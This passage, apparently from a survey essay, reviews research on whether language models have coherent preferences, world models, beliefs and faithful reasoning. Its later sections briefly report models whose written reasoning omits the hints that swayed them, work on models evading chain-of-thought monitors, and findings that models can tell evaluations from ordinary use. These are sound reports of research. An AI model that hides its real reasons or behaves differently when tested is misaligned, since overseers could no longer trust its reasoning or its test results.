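These utilities fitted larger models better. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, in which the model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Choosing by coin toss would produce a cycle in a quarter of triples. In larger models, the utility of a gamble was also closer to the average utility of its possible results. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

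A lack of cycles is weak evidence by itself. A program that always picked the alphabetically first description would never produce a cycle, and a utility function would fit its choices perfectly. The results on gambles and open questions are better evidence, because alphabetical order would not explain them. The researchers also translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options and rephrased the question. The fitted utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stayed highly correlated across these changes.

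High correlations across hundreds of outcomes can still hide many reversals between outcomes that are close together. This matters for the study's most striking result, that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. To calculate such exchange rates, the researchers fitted the utility of N lives as

$U(N) = a\ln N + b$

As an invented example, suppose that a is 0.2 for both countries and b is 0.46 higher for Japan. One Japanese life then has the same utility as ten American lives, because 0.2 × ln 10 is 0.46. With variances of 0.5, however, the model would choose one Japanese life over one American life only 68% of the time, and ten American lives over one American life equally often. An extreme exchange rate can therefore result from a slight preference between countries if the number of lives has little effect on the model's choices.

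### Wording, order and whose preferences they are

Other studies have found that models' stated preferences depend on how researchers ask. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, gave 43 models questions from a US census survey. The models favoured answers in particular positions or with particular labels, such as the letter A. When the researchers randomised the order of the answers to remove this bias, the models' responses were close to uniformly random. But the questions were about people's lives, and a model has no household or commute to report, so the result may not apply to choices between outcomes.

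*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger et al., 2024) found that models answered political questions differently when they could reply freely than when they had to choose from a list. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) studied cultural values in leading models and also found that preferences were unstable across formats.

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o expresses indifference by always answering "A" when a question doesn't let it say it is indifferent, which would explain the effects of order. When choosing between $3,000 and a car, it always answered "A", whichever option came first. It always chose the money when the amount was $10,000, and always chose the car when the amount was $1,000. Treating "always A" answers as a 50–50 split also made the utilities better at predicting held-out choices.

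GPT-4o would give the same answers if it slightly preferred the car to $3,000 but had a stronger bias towards the letter A. Averaging over both orders would hide this preference. An experimenter could try to separate the two explanations by adding a "no preference" option or asking for the answer in a full sentence.

Even if a model's choices were perfectly stable, they would not show whose preferences they express. Mazeika and colleagues had a Llama model answer as various American politicians. The utilities inferred from its answers as Bernie Sanders and as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, while those for Sanders and Donald Trump had a correlation of 0.13. Adding one line of instructions was enough to replace one set of preferences with another. Someone who takes Dennett's intentional stance could count all of these sets of preferences as real patterns, but would have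 to decide whether a preference belongs to the model or to a character it is playing. The same question arises when the instructions name no politician, because the helpful assistant that answers by default may also be a character.

To show reasoned choice, an experiment would first need to vary the framing more. None of the rewordings in *Utility Engineering* redescribed an outcome in a way known to sway people, such as changing "200 of 600 patients survive" to "400 of 600 patients die". Stable answers wouldn't be enough, though, because a program that gave the same answer to every question would also be stable. In *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026) therefore propose using two kinds of edit to test models that carry out tasks in many steps. A model's response should stay the same after irrelevant edits and change after relevant ones. For example, if a model prefers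 a parrot to $50, a new typeface shouldn't change its choice, but learning that the parrot needs expensive treatment might.

An experimenter would also need to intervene on the model's internal states. Mazeika and colleagues trained *linear probes*, simple formulas that estimate a quantity from a network's internal activity, to predict the utility of each outcome. In the larger models, the probes did almost as well as utilities fitted directly to the choices. The information is therefore present, but the model might not use it. A stronger experiment would raise the internal value for the parrot and check whether the model then chose the parrot over money, in gambles and in open questions. The researchers did retrain a small model to match a simulated citizens' assembly, but they trained it on answers to the same kind of question, and that training could change its answers in many ways.

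### From accurate prediction to understanding

Johannes Kepler could predict the planets' positions from the shapes of their orbits decades before Isaac Newton explained those shapes with a law of gravity. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a neural network that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's law. They trained a 109-million-parameter transformer, the type of network behind most language models, using only lists of coordinates from ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions in new solar systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

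The researchers then trained the network further to predict forces, a step called fine-tuning. If it already relied on Newton's law to predict orbits, it should have needed only a few examples. They gave it the true force at 1% of the points on the orbits in our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly.

A larger test used a program that searches for a formula to fit data. Under Newton's law, the force between two masses $m_1$ and $m_2$ at distance $r$ is proportional to $m_1 m_2/r^2$. The program found a different nonsensical formula for each of five samples of the network's predictions. One made the force proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$. The program did find Newton's law in all five samples when it was given predictions from a simple method that had received the true masses, positions and velocities.

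A planet's path doesn't reveal its mass, since a heavier planet would follow practically the same path. Vafa and colleagues partly addressed this possible objection by including two true forces from every test system in the fine-tuning data. In the test on our own solar system, they also scaled the forces so that each planet's largest force was 1, which made the planet's mass irrelevant. When they trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, the resulting formula was again wrong.

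They also ran a small test on three general-purpose models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model a planet's positions at 450 times and the force at ten of them, and asked it to predict the remaining forces. The instructions called the forces only "outcomes". Most of the predictions were poor, although these models' training data contains a great deal of physics. A model that can recite a law evidently won't always recognise where it applies.

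### Kepler or Newton

The network's failure to recover Newton's law does not show what it had learned instead. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure to how Vafa and colleagues encoded positions. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network began training with no information about which bins were neighbours. It never fully learned which were, and this would have made distances hard to calculate.

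Liu and colleagues trained new networks on a simpler task, with one planet and a sun of fixed mass. They used continuous coordinates and added noise during training so that the networks would learn to correct small errors. They also varied how many earlier positions a network could see, and then used probes to look for two kinds of information, shown here by how well a probe could recover it:

| Earlier positions visible | Force on the planet (R²) | Shape of the ellipse (R²) |
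| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | About 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | About 0.998 |

Networks given a long stretch of the orbit seem to have fitted an ellipse to it, as Kepler did. Those given only two positions encoded the force, as a Newtonian calculation would require. The Keplerian networks made more accurate predictions, because an ellipse is easier to fit to noisy data when the record is long. Ranking the networks by accuracy would therefore have wrongly placed the Keplerian ones closer to Newton.

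The force result is less surprising than it looks. If the time between observations, Δt, is short, Newton's laws imply that the next position is roughly

$r_{t+1} \approx 2r_t - r_{t-1} + a_t\,\Delta t^2$

where $a_t$ is the acceleration, which is proportional to the force. A network that has the last two positions and predicts the next one accurately therefore already contains enough information to recover the force by addition and subtraction. A probe could do this even if the network never used the force as a step in its own calculation.

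An intervention would be more informative. Researchers could alter the part of the network that seems to encode the force. If the network uses that part, it should then predict the path that the altered force would produce. Researchers could also give the planet a sudden push, so that its earlier positions no longer matched its orbit. A network that fits an ellipse to 100 past positions should then predict badly for a while, but one that relies on the last two should recover almost at once. Liu and colleagues suspect that only a Newtonian model would work in situations very unlike its training, but they did not test this.

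### A board inside the network

Kenneth Li and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, carried out such interventions on a transformer trained on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. The network was never shown a board or told the rules, but it learned to predict legal moves almost without error. Using probes, the researchers could tell from its internal activity which squares were empty and which player held each of the others. When they altered this activity to represent a different board, the network's predictions changed to fit the new board, even if no legal game could have led to it. The average number of errors in predicting which moves were legal on the new board fell from more than 2.5 to about 0.1.

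This is good evidence that the network uses something like a board to choose its moves. However, Vafa and colleagues also tested networks trained on Othello and found that they didn't reliably use the board for new tasks. When the researchers fine-tuned one type of network to report the board, it often got squares wrong but still identified exactly the right legal moves. It had apparently learned as much about the board as it needed to predict moves.

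They also trained transformers to judge which player had more pieces on the board. Those that had first learned to predict moves were right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for those that started from scratch. So the networks had learned a lot about the board from predicting moves, even though they hadn't learned to treat two move sequences alike whenever both led to the same position.

Predicting the next move or position is a single task, so the theorems about agents with many goals don't settle whether these networks should have a world model. The experiments suggest that a network can have an internal model detailed enough for the task it learned but unreliable for others. To show that a network understands gravity, researchers would need to find one representation that it uses across several tasks, such as predicting orbits, forces and the effects of a push. They would also need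 to show that altering this representation correctly changes the network's answers on all of those tasks.

### When an internal state counts as a belief

A model's true answers can be evidence of justified belief only if the model has beliefs. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four conditions that an internal representation should meet before we treat it as something like a belief. A representation can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

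| Condition | What it requires | A representation that fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | It is mostly right about things the model should know | One that marks "Paris is in Spain" as true |
| Coherence | It respects logical relations between claims | One that marks both a claim and its denial as true |
| Uniformity | It works the same way across subjects | One that marks truth in geography but not in chemistry |
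| Use | The model relies on it to produce its output | One that researchers can alter without changing any answers |

Accuracy alone would be a poor test of whether a probe detects truth. The probe might instead detect whether a sentence resembles statements people often make, which would usually match the truth for simple facts. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes trained to separate true sentences from false ones could fail on sentences with "not" added. A probe that fails this way has probably found something other than truth.

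Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, found directions in the internal activity of Llama models that separated simple true statements from false ones. By shifting the activity along such a direction, they could make a model treat a false statement as true, or the reverse, which is evidence that the model uses the representation. This is a better reason to attribute beliefs to a model than correct answers are, at least for simple factual statements. But none of the four conditions requires justification, so a representation could meet them all even if the model had learned a true claim from a forged document.

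### Telling belief from knowledge

In *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact*, Suzgun and colleagues (2025) gave 24 models 13,000 questions to test whether models can handle the concepts of belief and knowledge. In one type of question, the user states a false belief and asks whether she has it. For example, she might write that she believes Sydney is the capital of Australia, then ask, "Do I believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia?" The right answer is yes, even though the capital is Canberra.

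All the models did worse on this task when the belief was false. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2% for true beliefs to 64.4% for false ones, and DeepSeek R1's fell from over 90% to 14.4%. Newer models correctly acknowledged a third person's false beliefs 95% of the time, but the user's false beliefs only 62.6% of the time. The researchers also found that most models did not robustly grasp that people can only know what is true.

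The models do better with a third person's false beliefs than with the user's, which suggests that they don't simply lack the concept of a false belief. Developers train them to correct users' mistakes, and the models may be answering a question about Australia when the user has asked about her own belief. This is still a serious failure in a model that has to keep track of what a patient or a witness believes.

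The study provides less evidence about whether the models themselves have justified beliefs. If Goldman is right about young children, a model might have justified beliefs without being able to handle these concepts. The results matter more on Sellars's view, because a model that confuses what someone believes with what is true is unlikely to know whether its own reports are reliable.

### Whether the stated reasons produced the answer

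Models asked why they gave an answer usually provide reasons, often good ones. But reasons justify a belief only if the belief is based on them, and a model might produce its answer in one way and its explanation in another. Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested this by showing models example questions in which the correct answer was always "A". The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when A was wrong, and wrote plausible explanations that almost never mentioned the pattern. The shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's study similarly explained their choice of stockings without mentioning what had influenced it.

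More recent models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning often omits what influenced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%.

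A model that follows a professor's hint isn't necessarily making a mistake, because a professor's opinion can be a good reason to believe something. But if the model's written reasoning presents only a calculation, anyone who checks the calculation isn't checking the model's actual reason for its answer.

Researchers can sometimes find out what a model did by examining its internal activity. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated the total while another determined that it must end in 5, and together they produced 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in school. The answer was correct and the explanation was valid arithmetic, but it didn't describe what the model had done.

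In another example from the same study, a model reached its answer through a sensible intermediate step. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated a representation of Texas and then answered Austin. When the researchers replaced that representation with one of California, the answer changed to Sacramento. The model also had a more direct route from Dallas to Austin, so it was partly working out the answer and partly recalling it.

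Written reasoning may also be more informative when a task is too hard to do without it. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, Emmons and colleagues (2025) argue that a model that needs to write down its steps to solve a problem has to reveal much of what it is doing. Lanham and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested whether answers depend on the written steps by cutting the reasoning short or inserting mistakes. The effect on the answer varied greatly from task to task. If a model gives the same answer after its argument has become invalid, the answer probably did not depend on that argument.

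### Misleading evidence

An experiment on justified belief must also test how a model responds to bad evidence. On a reliabilist view, if a model has beliefs, they might be justified just because its training usually leads to true ones. Those who think justification requires evidence would want to see the model's confidence depend on how good its evidence is. Correct answers to ordinary questions can't show this, because a model that had memorised the answers would do equally well.

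Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, gave models real web pages with conflicting answers to contested questions. The models relied heavily on a page's relevance to the question and largely ignored features that people consider important, such as scientific references and a neutral tone. Those features are imperfect signs of reliability, but a model swayed mainly by relevance will be easy to mislead with a page written to match the question.

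A more controlled test could give a model two conflicting reports about whether a bridge is open, one from the highways agency and one from an anonymous post. The experimenter would swap the claims between the two sources across trials. In some trials, the prompt would add that the agency's website had been hacked that morning, and in others that the agency had changed its logo. A model that weighed the evidence should usually follow the agency, lose confidence after the hack and ignore the logo change. The experimenter could then alter the model's internal estimate of the agency's reliability and check whether its answer changed accordingly.

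Upreti and colleagues propose a related test for models that work on long tasks. The experimenter inserts a fact that contradicts later information and checks whether the model notices without prompting. They intend the test to measure behaviour and leave open whether a model that passes understands anything. They have not yet run it. Even a well-designed test may be a poor guide to behaviour elsewhere, since Needham and colleagues (2025) found in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* that models can often tell a test from ordinary use.
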